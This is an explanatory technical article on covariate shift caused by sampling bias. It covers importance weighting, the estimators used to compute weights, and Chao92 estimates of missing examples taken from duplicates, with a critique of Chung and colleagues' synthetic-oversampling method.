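# Covariate shift from sampling bias: can synthetic oversampling with KDE or SMOTE stand in for missing data?

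## How biased data collection separates training data from deployment data

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of cases in a machine-learning model's training data differs from the mix in deployment, while the relation between a case and its correct answer stays the same. A common cause is sampling bias, which makes some members of a population more likely than others to enter the training data. The usual corrections need at least a sample of the deployment data. *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization* (Chung, Haas and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that uses only the training data to estimate how many examples are missing, then generates synthetic examples to stand in for them. How well these can replace the missing data depends on which examples are missing and why.

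### Inputs, labels and error

A supervised learning model learns from examples, each pairing an input with a label. The input, x, is what the modeller knows about a case, such as a patient's age, weight and past diagnoses. The label, y, is what the model should predict, such as whether the patient develops diabetes within two years. A distribution describes how common each kind of case is. The training inputs were drawn from the training distribution, p'(x), while the target distribution, p(x), describes the inputs in deployment. The model has to learn p(y|x), the probability of each label among cases with the same input x.

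A loss function turns a prediction into a penalty. Squared loss, for instance, is (y − f(x))², where f(x) is the prediction. Fitting a model means choosing f so that the training error, the average loss over the training examples, is small. Test error is the average loss on data from the target distribution, and it is the number that matters to anyone who relies on the model. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. (Chung and colleagues call the gap "generalization error", a phrase many other authors use for test error itself.)

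In these terms, covariate shift means that p(x) differs from p'(x) while p(y|x) is the same in both settings. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input. In prior probability shift, the proportions of the classes change but the cases within each class look as they did before, as when spam grows from a third of all email to two thirds. In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on predicting ecosystem fluxes, uses "covariate shift" more broadly for any change in p(x), whether or not p(y|x) also changes. Chung and colleagues need the stricter meaning because, if p(y|x) changed, a correct label in the training data could be wrong in deployment, and so could the labels of synthetic examples modelled on that data.

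### How selection changes the mix

Write s = 1 if a case enters the training data and s = 0 if it does not. If the chance of entering depends on x alone, then

p'(x) = p(x) · P(s = 1 | x) / P(s = 1), and p'(y|x) = p(y|x).

In the first equation, data collection over- or under-represents each region of input space according to the probability that a case there is collected. In the second, cases with the same x have the same distribution of y whether or not they were collected. These two conditions together define covariate shift.

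Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, distinguish four cases. Selection that depends on neither x nor y introduces no bias. Selection on x alone produces covariate shift, and selection on y alone changes the class proportions. If selection depends on both, the labels at a given x are no longer typical. For example, if the sicker patients of every age drop out of a study, the ones who remain look too healthy at every age. Chauhan and colleagues concentrate on selection by x, which they regard as the most important case in practice. Modellers usually have to assume that selection depends on x alone. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, make the same assumption and note that modellers cannot test it directly with the observable data.

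The US census illustrates the size of sampling bias. Chung and colleagues cite the difficulty of reaching ethnic minorities, poor English speakers, homeless people, undocumented immigrants and children. The Census Bureau (2022) checked the 2020 count against an independent follow-up survey and estimated the error in the national total at −0.24%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the census undercounted Hispanic residents by 4.99%, Black residents by 3.30%, and American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations by 5.64%, while it overcounted non-Hispanic White residents by 1.64%. Chung and colleagues stress the "complete absence" of some people more than their underrepresentation, but the undercounts for these broad groups are only a few per cent. Anyone wholly absent must belong to a finer category that the published figures do not separate.

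Health records can leave people out entirely. Lisa Parker, a bioethicist interviewed for *Fairness in Precision Medicine* (Ferryman and Pitcan, 2018), pointed out that nobody collects data on people outside any health care system. People who do have records may have poor ones. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) studied 134,513 participants in a US research programme who had both health records and survey answers. Its diabetes model caught 66.4% of new cases among people with standard access to care, compared with 57.0% among people who had delayed care and 58.2% among people who struggled to afford it.

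Incomplete records were evidently part of the problem, because the 58.2% rose to 69.4% when the researchers added conditions that patients had reported themselves. Scarcity can hardly be the main explanation, since more than half the participants reported trouble with access. If records are incomplete, two people with identical records may differ in health, so p(y|x), where x is what the record contains, is not the same for both groups. This suggests a problem other than covariate shift, and adding more examples with equally incomplete records would not fix it.

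Chung and colleagues name outdated sources as the other cause. Their example is a model that predicts height from weight, trained on the US population of the 1980s. This fits the definition of covariate shift only if the distribution of weights has changed while people of a given weight are as tall as before. If people of every height have grown heavier, then someone who weighs 80 kilograms today is shorter on average than someone who weighed 80 kilograms then, and p(y|x) has changed.

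Some selection happens after collection. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey gives the example of handwriting data from which someone has discarded the illegible characters. If some characters are illegible more often than others, this cleaning removes more of them.

### Missing by chance and missing systematically

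Even when p' equals p, a finite sample misses some kinds of case by chance. Chung and colleagues call these absences "benign", and a larger sample fills them in. Absences are "malignant" when the collection process gives some cases too little chance of being included. A larger sample from the same process may add a few more of these cases, but their share stays as low as before, and cases with no chance of being included never appear.

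One way to tell sampling bias from chance is to check whether the same groups are missed repeatedly. GAO's *2020 Census* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the census undercounted Black and Hispanic residents, young children and renters in both 2010 and 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists the same groups as persistently undercounted since 1990. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern over four censuses.

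Chung and colleagues define the missing examples as everything in the test set T that is not in the training set S. They acknowledge that some examples will be missing even without any shift, so a count of missing examples includes both harmless and harmful absences.

An important distinction among systematic absences is whether a region of input space is thin, with few training examples compared with deployment, or empty, with none. In the selection formula, P(s = 1 | x) is small but positive in a thin region and zero in an empty one. For example, a lender learns whether applicants repay only by lending to them. If it approves a few applicants with low credit scores, that region is thin. If it rejects everyone below a cut-off, the region below the cut-off is empty, and the lender has no repayment records from it, however many loans it has made.

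*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the training distribution determines p'(y|x) only where training inputs can occur. In empty regions, where they cannot occur, p'(y|x) is arbitrary, so the data cannot be used to test the assumption that it equals p(y|x). Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no empty regions. Ulichney and Coston, for example, require the ratio p(x)/p'(x) to stay below a fixed bound. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), an earlier version of Chen and Xia's paper, identifies similar assumptions under other names in causal inference and importance sampling.

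### A worked example

Suppose y = x², with no noise. Training inputs are spread evenly over the interval [0, 1] and deployment inputs evenly over [0, 2]. This is covariate shift because the relation between x and y is the same in both settings and only the distribution of x differs. Half of all deployment cases fall between 1 and 2, where there is no training data.

The modeller fits a straight line by least squares, with unlimited training data. The slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which on [0, 1] is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1. The intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The fitted line is therefore x − 1/6, and its mean squared error is 1/180 in training and 121/180 in deployment. At x = 2, the line gives 1.83, but the true value is 4.

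| Prediction | Mean squared error on [0, 1] (training) | Mean squared error on [0, 2] (deployment) | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6, the best line for training | 0.0056 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2x − 2/3, the best line for deployment | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 1.5 for every input | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 |
| x² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best line for deployment fits the training data sixteen times worse than x − 1/6 does, so anyone who chooses a line by training error will reject it, however many examples they gather from [0, 1]. Holding out part of the training data as a check does not help, because the held-out part also comes from [0, 1], where x − 1/6 has an error of 0.0056. Ulichney and Coston warn that average performance on a held-out set can hide failures in regions that are more common in deployment.

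In the third row of the table, predicting 1.5 for everything closes the generalisation gap completely, yet the test error is more than double that of the badly fitted line. Chung and colleagues want both a low test error and a small gap, and they often report the gap. A smaller gap is not evidence of a better model unless test error also falls.

A quadratic model, fitted to the same data from [0, 1], recovers y = x² exactly and makes no error in either setting. The straight line's error in deployment therefore came from the shift combined with a model of the wrong form. A straight line can follow the curve closely on one stretch or the other but not on both, and the training data determined which. Storkey makes the general point that if the model of p(y|x) is correct, a change in p(x) is no reason to change its predictions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified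 Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems, when the model form is right, ordinary fitting on the training data with no correction does as well in deployment as any method can, up to a constant factor.

The shift still increases the quadratic's error when the labels are noisy. If the noise has variance σ², a quadratic fitted to n examples from [0, 1] has an expected squared error in deployment of about 129σ²/n, not counting the noise itself. With n examples from [0, 2], the error would be 3σ²/n, about 43 times smaller. The quadratic's error shrinks as n grows, whereas the straight line's error of 0.67 does not. The quadratic also works beyond x = 1 only because the true curve happens to remain quadratic there. A function that follows x² up to 1 and then stays flat would produce identical training data.

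A sparsely sampled region causes much less error than one with no samples at all. If one training example in twenty comes from the stretch between 1 and 2, the fitted line becomes roughly 1.43x − 0.35, and its deployment error falls from 0.67 to about 0.26. Giving those few examples more weight could bring the line all the way to 2x − 2/3.

Few real models are linear, but simulations with standard classifiers also show that the loss from covariate shift depends on how hard the true relation is to learn. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, trained classifiers on 20,000 points and then moved or stretched the distribution of the test inputs. With two input features, random forests were the most robust method and lost between 0.1% and 2.08% of their performance. With four, the complexity of the true classification rule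 mattered most, and losses exceeded 25% in most cases. The models were also biased towards regions where training points were dense.

### What the modeller has from deployment

A modeller's remedies depend on what deployment data are available. If the data are labelled, the modeller can estimate test error directly from the average loss on them, and can also train on them. A few labelled points between 1 and 2 would be enough to show that the line x − 1/6 fits badly there.

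Deployment inputs are often available before their labels. A hospital considering a diagnostic model, for example, knows who its patients are before it knows their outcomes. Unlabelled inputs show where the deployment cases lie, but not how wrong the predictions are there. They are enough for importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by p(x)/p'(x), and Ulichney and Coston use a related calculation to estimate test error before deployment. Both methods require the training data to overlap with the deployment data. In the worked example, unlabelled inputs would show that half the cases lie beyond 1, but the training set would contain no examples there to weight.

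The hardest case is having no data from deployment, labelled or unlabelled. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation, in contrast to domain adaptation, where some deployment data are available. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) observes that existing methods either assume a specific kind of shift or need samples from deployment. They need one or the other because nobody can tell from training inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] whether deployment inputs will cover [0, 2], [−1, 1] or [0, 1] again.

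Chung and colleagues nevertheless claim that their methods work without any deployment data. They use duplicates across the overlapping sources that make up a training set to estimate how many examples are still unseen. They then generate synthetic examples to stand in for these, using either kernel density estimation (KDE), which in effect adds random noise to real examples, or the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), which places new points between neighbouring ones.

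## Weighting the training examples, and why it needs data from deployment

Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, changes how much each training example counts. Each example gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/p'(x), its density in deployment divided by its density in training, so a kind of case that is twice as common in deployment as in training counts double. Weighting is the natural baseline for judging synthetic examples, because both are meant to make the training set resemble the target distribution, but weighting adds no invented data.

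### Why weighting works

Let L be the loss of a given model f on one case. Then

test error = ∫∫ L · p(y|x) · p(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ [p(x)/p'(x)] · L · p(y|x) · p'(x) dy dx = expected weighted training loss.

The second line only multiplies and divides by p'(x). It describes the training data because, under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in training as in deployment. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) also requires p'(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is, because otherwise the ratio has a zero denominator.

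Suppose a training set has 900 examples from region A and 100 from region B, while deployment cases split evenly between the two. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 in A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 in B. If a model gets 10% of cases wrong in A and 40% in B, its training error is 13% and its deployment error is 25%. The weighted training error is also 25%, because the weights give each region half of the total weight.

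An example from B now counts nine times as much as one from A. The modeller could get the same fit by random oversampling, with nine copies of every B example. Either way, the model still learns about B from 100 real cases, and any chance pattern in those cases also counts nine times as much.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this cost. Here Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is about 2,778, which gives 360. If labels are equally noisy in both regions, a weighted average of the 1,000 labels is as uncertain as a plain average of 360. The cost rises quickly as B gets thinner:

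| Examples from B, out of 1,000 | Weight on each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 |
| 0 | undefined | no valid correction |

In the fourth row, a single example represents half of the deployment cases. In the last row, B is an empty region, so every example comes from A and has the same weight, and the weighted fit is identical to the unweighted one. The same happens with the straight line fitted to y = x² on [0, 1], where each training example gets a weight of 0.5 and the line stays at x − 1/6. When one training example in twenty comes from beyond 1, the weights that correct the line are 0.53 for examples in [0, 1] and 10 for those beyond it, and the effective sample size is only 19% of the actual one.

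### Estimating the weights

Modellers rarely know either density, so they estimate the ratio from the training inputs and a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs. The most direct way is to estimate each density by KDE, which adds up smooth bumps centred on the observed points, and then divide the deployment density by the training density. The result depends on the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bumps. If it is too narrow, the estimate of the training density p'(x) falls almost to zero between training points, and dividing by it makes some weights extremely large. If it is too wide, both estimates become too smooth and the weights move towards 1. In *Robust Correction of Sampling Bias using Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Mazaheri, Jain and Bruck (2020) called these methods "extremely sensitive" to the bandwidth and found that badly tuned weights can do much worse than no weights.

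A classifier avoids estimating either density. The modeller pools the two sets of inputs, marks each training input z = 1 and each deployment input z = −1, and trains a model to tell them apart. Applying Bayes' rule twice gives the formula that Bickel and colleagues use:

p(x)/p'(x) = [P(z = 1)/P(z = −1)] · [1/P(z = 1 | x) − 1].

Suppose 1,000 deployment inputs, 500 from each region, are added to the 1,000 training inputs above. In B, 100 of the 600 pooled inputs are training inputs, so P(z = 1 | x) is 1/6 and the weight is 6 − 1 = 5. In A, the fraction is 900/1,400, which gives a weight of 0.56. If a classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, they hardly overlap, which is a problem. Bickel and colleagues fit this classifier and the final prediction model together, because fixing the weights first does not generally lead to the best joint solution.

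Kernel mean matching chooses the weights directly. It describes each input by a set of features Φ(x) and looks for weights αᵢ that minimise

‖(1/m) Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ Φ(xⱼ)‖²,

where the first sum runs over the m training inputs and the second over the n deployment inputs. Each weight must lie between zero and a chosen cap, and their average must be close to 1. If the only feature is whether a case lies in B, its average is 0.1 in training and 0.5 in deployment, and a weight of 5 on the B examples makes them equal. With a rich enough kernel (the function that defines the features), matching the averages matches every moment of the two distributions.

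*Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues) introduces KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure. KLIEP builds the weight function ŵ(x) from smooth bumps centred on deployment inputs. It chooses their heights to maximise the sum of log ŵ(x) over the deployment inputs, while keeping the average of ŵ over the training inputs at 1. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from p(x) to the reweighted training distribution ŵ(x)p'(x). The modeller can choose the width of the bumps by comparing this sum on deployment inputs left out of the fit, which requires no labels.

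Sugiyama and colleagues compared these estimators on nine benchmark datasets with between 7 and 21 features. They made the training and deployment inputs differ along one feature, gave each method 100 labelled training examples and 500 unlabelled deployment inputs, and repeated the test 100 times.

| Source of the weights | Average test error (no weighting = 1.00) |
|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.94 |
| Kernel mean matching, at three kernel widths | 0.98, 1.00 and 1.20 |
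| Classifier (logistic regression) | 1.06 |
| Two kernel density estimates | 1.07 |

Only KLIEP, which the same researchers developed, clearly beat leaving the data unweighted, by 6%. Results also varied widely from one repeat to the next. In a separate simulation, the error of the KDE weights rose sharply as the number of features grew from 1 to 20. Mazaheri and colleagues later found that KLIEP's automatic tuning can also fail, leaving a classifier worse than an unweighted one.

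Some estimators also make it harder to detect regions with no training data. The true weights average 1 over the training distribution if the training data cover all of deployment, and less if they do not. In the straight-line example the average is 0.5, because the training data cover half of the deployment cases. Kernel mean matching and KLIEP force the average to 1 or close to it, even when coverage is incomplete.

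### When the model needs no weights

Even perfect weights can make a model worse. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the density ratio is the best weight in large samples if the model has the wrong form. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x), no weighting does better in large samples than ordinary fitting. Tian (2024), in the course slides *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for this. The true parameters minimise the expected loss at every x, so they also minimise its average over any distribution of x. Weighting changes that distribution but not the best parameters, and it increases the variance of the estimates.

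The 900/100 example shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose the model is a single constant, meant to estimate the average label in deployment, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the labels. Weighting nearly triples the variance of the estimate, from σ²/1,000 to σ²/360. If A and B have the same average label, a constant is the right model and weighting has no benefit. If their averages differ by d, the plain average has a bias of 0.4d, however large the sample. Weighting then gives a lower expected squared error once d exceeds about a tenth of σ. With only 90 examples from A and 10 from B, d must exceed a third of σ.

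Modellers can also correct for part of the shift by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes full correction as unbiased but numerically unstable, and partial correction as robust but biased. In the example, λ = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 360 to 800 but lowers B's share of the total weight from 50% to 25%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) uses the same exponent to set the strength of the correction in least squares.

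### Flexible models

Recent theory only partly supports the idea that a model flexible enough to follow almost any curve is correctly specified by default. Much of that theory concerns kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a case's similarity to the training examples and penalises functions that are not smooth. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) calls such a model well specified if the true function belongs to the family that the kernel generates.

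Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove error bounds for both situations. If the model family contains the true function and the largest weight W is finite, the bound shrinks at the same rate in the number of examples n with or without weighting, but depends differently on W. In one common setting, it is proportional to √(W/n) with the true weights and to W/√n without them. If W grows a hundredfold, keeping the bound the same takes 100 times as much data with weighting and 10,000 times as much without. These are upper limits on the error, so the real difference may be smaller. If the family doesn't contain the true function, the extra error from leaving out the weights can be arbitrarily large.

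Weighting helped substantially in their experiments. On four datasets of human activity, they trained on one person's data and tested on another's. Estimated weights cut the mean squared error from 10 to 5.0, from 26.6 to 13.5, from 3.7 to 1.8 and from 7.8 to 4.8. Two people may differ in p(y|x) as well as in p(x), so this is not a pure test of covariate shift. But the models were flexible and each had at least 15,000 training examples, so flexibility alone evidently did not make weighting redundant.

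Assuming that the weights have a maximum is restrictive, because the ratio p(x)/p'(x) grows without limit in one tail even for two normal distributions of equal width whose means are one standard deviation apart. The bounds of Della Vecchia and colleagues then shrink more slowly with n, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimators for such cases. The effective sample size is about 37% of n with one feature shifted this way, and 0.7% with five independent features shifted this way.

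Many of those features may have nothing to do with the label. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how weighting for such features affects the error in a model where only one feature affects the label and the predictor is a constant. Weighting for a shift in an irrelevant feature multiplies the leading term of the excess error by 1 + τ²/3, where τ is the strength of the shift, between −1 and 1. Weighting for ten irrelevant features with τ = 0.9 would multiply that term by about 11. But ignoring a shift in the relevant feature leaves an excess error that more data cannot remove. Jiao and colleagues therefore compress the inputs into a few features that predict the label, and estimate the weights from those.

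On Moon, a simulated dataset, a predictor using the compressed features reached 84.8% accuracy without weights, 81.6% with weights from the original inputs, and 91.1% with weights from the compressed features. The last variant also performed best of the four compared on each of the other five datasets. On a set of office-object photographs, its advantage over other methods depended on the networks' starting point. When they started from pretrained image features, training without correction beat it on three of the four target collections, in one case by 95.8% to 85.9%. Good features can apparently matter more than good weights, although Jiao and colleagues note that these photographs may not satisfy the covariate-shift assumption.

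A large neural network that can fit every training example drives each loss close to zero, and multiplying such a small loss by a weight of five barely changes it. The weights then have little influence on where training ends. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, the fitted boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, whatever the weights. In image classification, the weights mattered mainly early in training, and a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect. Its three experiments on covariate shift showed little difference in test accuracy, possibly because the data did not suit the question. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the same early effect, but for class imbalance rather than covariate shift.

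### What the modeller must know about deployment

Each weight has the deployment density p(x) in its numerator, so it cannot be computed from the training inputs alone. For the sample of 900 A and 100 B, the right weight on B is 1 if B makes up 10% of deployment, 5 if it makes up 50%, and 9 if it makes up 90%.

The weights can be computed without p(x) if each case's probability of entering the sample is known. Rearranging the selection formula gives w(x) = P(s = 1)/P(s = 1 | x), so a case that was half as likely to be selected gets twice the weight. Survey designers often set these probabilities themselves. A lender can estimate them by comparing accepted and rejected applicants, as Bickel and colleagues describe, because it has the rejected applicants' details. If the lender rejects everyone below a strict cut-off, the selection probability there is zero and the weight is again undefined.

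The lender has unlabelled deployment inputs during training, so Chung and colleagues go too far in arguing that these are available only in settings such as data science competitions. But such inputs are hard to get when the target is a whole population. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, point out that collecting a representative set of medical records for the entire United States would be prohibitively expensive and could conflict with privacy rules. Registries and census data more often supply a few variables, such as age, sex and income, along with averages for some others. Weights based on age and income can correct the mix of ages and incomes, but not a shift in health among people of the same age and income.

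Chung and colleagues do not use even this much. One of their two methods still weights the training examples, but it gets the weights from duplicate counts.

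## Estimating how many examples are missing from duplicates in the training data

When several sources list members of the same population, the overlap between the lists indicates how many members are missing from all of them. If a dozen websites name mostly the same solar-energy companies, few companies are probably missing, but if most of the companies appear on only one site, many more probably appear on none. *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (Chung, Mortensen and colleagues, 2015) used this idea to correct database totals, such as the number of people who work for US technology companies. Chung and colleagues later applied it to training data.

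Duplicates can stand in for deployment data if deployment cases come evenly from a finite population, so that each member counts once. Suppose region b of input space contains N_b of the population's N members, and the training data, without duplicates, contain c_b of them out of a total of c. The importance weight for the region is then

p(b)/p'(b) = (N_b/N) / (c_b/c), which is proportional to N_b/c_b.

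We know c_b from the training data, so only N_b has to be estimated. If the data include 60 of 120 small companies and 90 of 100 large ones, each small company should count 1.8 times as much as each large one. Chung and colleagues do not derive their method this way, but the formula shows how counting could correct covariate shift without test data. The correction depends on the fraction missing in each region. If every region lacks the same fraction, the mix of cases is already right, however many are missing.

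### From singletons to a total

Statisticians call estimating how many kinds of things a sample has missed the unseen species problem. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) traces it to the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya and then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip. In training data, each distinct item is a species and each record of it is a specimen.

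Let n be the number of records, c the number of distinct items, and fᵢ the number of items that appear exactly i times. Items that appear once are singletons. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n.

Coverage is the probability that the next record from the same sources will repeat a known item. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls the probability that the next record will be of something new the missing mass. The fraction of records whose item appears only once, f₁/n, estimates the missing mass because each of those f₁ records would have been new if it had arrived last.

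If every item is equally easy to find, the total number of items is about c/Ĉ, an estimate that *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) attributes to Darroch and Ratcliff. If some items are much easier to find than others, they produce most of the duplicates and c/Ĉ is too low. Chao92, the estimator that Chung and colleagues use, adds a correction:

N̂ = c/Ĉ + f₁γ̂²/Ĉ,

γ̂² = max{(c/Ĉ) · Σ i(i − 1)fᵢ / [n(n − 1)] − 1, 0}.

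Here γ is the coefficient of variation of the items' chances of appearing, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is zero when all the chances are equal.

Take 100 records of 60 distinct items, of which 40 appear once, 10 twice and 10 four times.

- Coverage is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6, so c/Ĉ is 60/0.6 = 100.
- The sum Σ i(i − 1)fᵢ is 2 × 10 + 12 × 10 = 140, so γ̂² is 100 × 140/9,900 − 1, or about 0.41.
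- The correction is 40 × 0.41/0.6, or about 28.
- The estimated total is about 128, so about 68 items are missing.

The missing items make up 53% of the estimated population but only 40% of the sampling probability, because they are harder to find than the average item. Collecting more records from the same sources would not find them all quickly. The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts 40 − 10 + 0 − 10 = 20 new items in another 100 records.

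### Choosing a feature and dividing it into buckets

Chung and colleagues pick one feature, divide its range into buckets and make a separate estimate for each, because a total for the whole dataset does not show where the missing items lie. They use the feature most correlated with the label, so that the counts are relevant to the prediction, and mention entropy and variance as alternative criteria.

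However, they have to measure the correlation in the biased data. Suppose y = x + z, where x and z are independent and spread evenly in the population, x over [0, 2] and z over [0, 1.5]. In the population, x correlates more strongly with y than z does, but if only one training example in twenty has x above 1, z correlates more strongly in the training data. The buckets would then divide up z, although the bias is in x.

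The bucketing algorithm sorts all the records, including duplicates, by the chosen feature and adds them to a bucket one at a time. Once coverage reaches a threshold θ, which is 0.5 in the paper's example, the algorithm closes the bucket and starts another. The threshold prevents buckets that contain only singletons, which have zero coverage and make Chao92 divide by zero. In 2015, Chung and colleagues found fixed-width buckets to be of little practical use and recommended relying on the estimates only when coverage exceeded 40%. They also showed that when all items are equally easy to find, splitting a dataset into even halves can raise the estimated total but not lower it.

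The later algorithm checks each bucket's coverage but not its size. Records of the same item have the same feature value, so they are normally next to each other in the sorted list. If a bucket begins with an item that appears twice, coverage is 1 after two records, and the bucket closes with one distinct item and an estimate of none missing. An item that appears four times can fill two buckets by itself. Chung and colleagues probably had another safeguard, since their example divides 1,000 records into only three buckets.

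The stopping rule can also hide the differences in coverage it is supposed to reveal. Where items are hard to find, the algorithm widens the bucket until coverage reaches θ. If most buckets close just above θ, their estimated missing fractions are about the same, apart from the correction for γ. Chung and colleagues also mention equal-sized buckets with a minimum coverage, which would preserve more of the difference between thinly covered and well-covered regions.

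### Turning the counts into weights

The variant that adds no synthetic data weights each example in proportion to the number of items missing from its bucket. In Chung and colleagues' example, estimates of 150, 400 and 50 missing items give weights of 150/600, 400/600 and 50/600.

By the formula above, the weights should instead be proportional to N_b/c_b, or (observed + missing)/observed. The paper doesn't compare the two weightings or give the bucket sizes, so the table uses two illustrative sets of sizes, each totaling 1,000 distinct items.

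| Items observed (illustrative) | Estimated missing | Paper's weight | Weight implied by the counts | Share of total weight under the paper's rule | Estimated share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 20% | 28% |
| 400 | 400 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 73% | 50% |
| 300 | 50 | 0.08 | 1.17 | 7% | 22% |
| | | | | | |
| 100 | 150 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 4% | 16% |
| 800 | 400 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 94% | 75% |
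| 100 | 50 | 0.08 | 1.50 | 1% | 9% |

With the first set of sizes, the paper's rule correctly increases the middle bucket's weight, but by far too much. The bucket holds 40% of the observed items and an estimated 50% of the population, yet it ends up with 73% of the weight. With the second set, the rule makes the mix worse than no correction would. The middle bucket has the most missing items only because it has the most items, and it is already over-represented, at 80% of the observed items against 75% of the population. The rule raises its share to 94%.

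The problem is clearest in a bucket with no missing items. Its examples get a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from them, although the counts imply a weight of 1.

Generating synthetic examples avoids this mistake. Adding 150 synthetic items to 300 real ones brings the bucket to 450, its estimated size in the population. Weighting gave the worst accuracy in Chung and colleagues' test on car fuel consumption, which they found "somewhat unexpected". The choice of weights may be part of the reason.

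### What the sources must be like

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), on deaths in Gaza, gives the classic assumptions behind estimates from overlapping lists: the population does not change between lists, everyone has the same chance of appearing, that chance is not close to zero, the lists are independent, and records are matched correctly. Chao92 relaxes the assumption of equal chances but depends on the others.

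Dependence between sources can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose two sources each list 100 members of a population of 400. If they are independent, they should share about 25, and 100 × 100/25 gives the right total. If the second source copies half its entries from the first, they share at least 50 and the estimate falls to 200 or less. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) notes that lists become correlated in this way when their compilers draw on some of the same underlying sources. Chung and colleagues give the example of people who fear the authorities. Such people may avoid every source, which also makes the lists more alike than independent ones would be.

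Sources that cover different parts of the population have the opposite effect. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes one list that mainly reaches people in region A and another that mainly reaches people in region B. These lists share few names, even if each covers its own region well, so an estimate that assumes the lists are independent will be too high.

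Chao92 assumes that any draw can repeat an earlier item, but in Chung and colleagues' model each source lists an item at most once. The difference is small when there are many sources of similar size, and simulations in the 2015 paper suggested that five sources are often enough. A source much larger than the others can make the estimate too high. Suppose the 60 items in the worked example come from a population of exactly 100, and a new source lists all 100. The data are now complete, but Chao92 estimates a total of about 128 because the 40 new items each appear only once.

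In 2015 Chung and colleagues saw the same effect when they asked crowd workers for the economic output of US states and one worker supplied almost all the early answers. Their alternative estimator simulates sources of the same sizes as the real ones and looks for the population that best reproduces the observed counts. It handled the dominant worker better, but it assumes that the items' probabilities of appearing follow a particular shape, and it sometimes returned only the number of items observed. The later method uses Chao92.

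The modeller must also keep the duplicates until the counting is done. In a dataset without them, every item is a singleton, coverage is zero and the estimate is infinite. Even a few matching errors have a large effect. If 5 of the 10 items that appear twice in the worked example go unmatched, perhaps because of misspelt names, they are counted as 10 extra singletons. Coverage falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the estimated number missing doubles from 68 to 136.

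The method can work well when the sources suit it. After 500 answers from crowd workers about US technology companies, the 2015 bucket estimate of total employment was about 2.5% above the Pew Research Center's figure of 3.95 million. This tests the counts less well than it seems to, because missing dozens of tiny companies would hardly change total employment but could change the weight on small companies a lot.

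### How far Chao92 can be from the truth

Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993), in *Estimating the Number of Species*, reviewed the available methods and provisionally preferred Chao92, so it was a reasonable choice. But they report that no estimator is unbiased for every population. Chao and Lee, who developed Chao92, found it "generally biased downward" when items differ in how easy they are to find, because it underestimates γ.

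In *A Penalized Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Approach to Species Richness Estimation*, Wang and Lindsay measured the bias in simulations with 1,000 species, about half of which appeared in each sample. They applied the estimator to species that appeared at most ten times, then added the number of more common species to the result.

| True coefficient of variation | Average estimated total (truth: 1,000) | Implied number missing (truth: about 500) |
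|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 911 | 411 |
| 0.71 | 843 | 343 |
| 1.00 | 777 | 277 |
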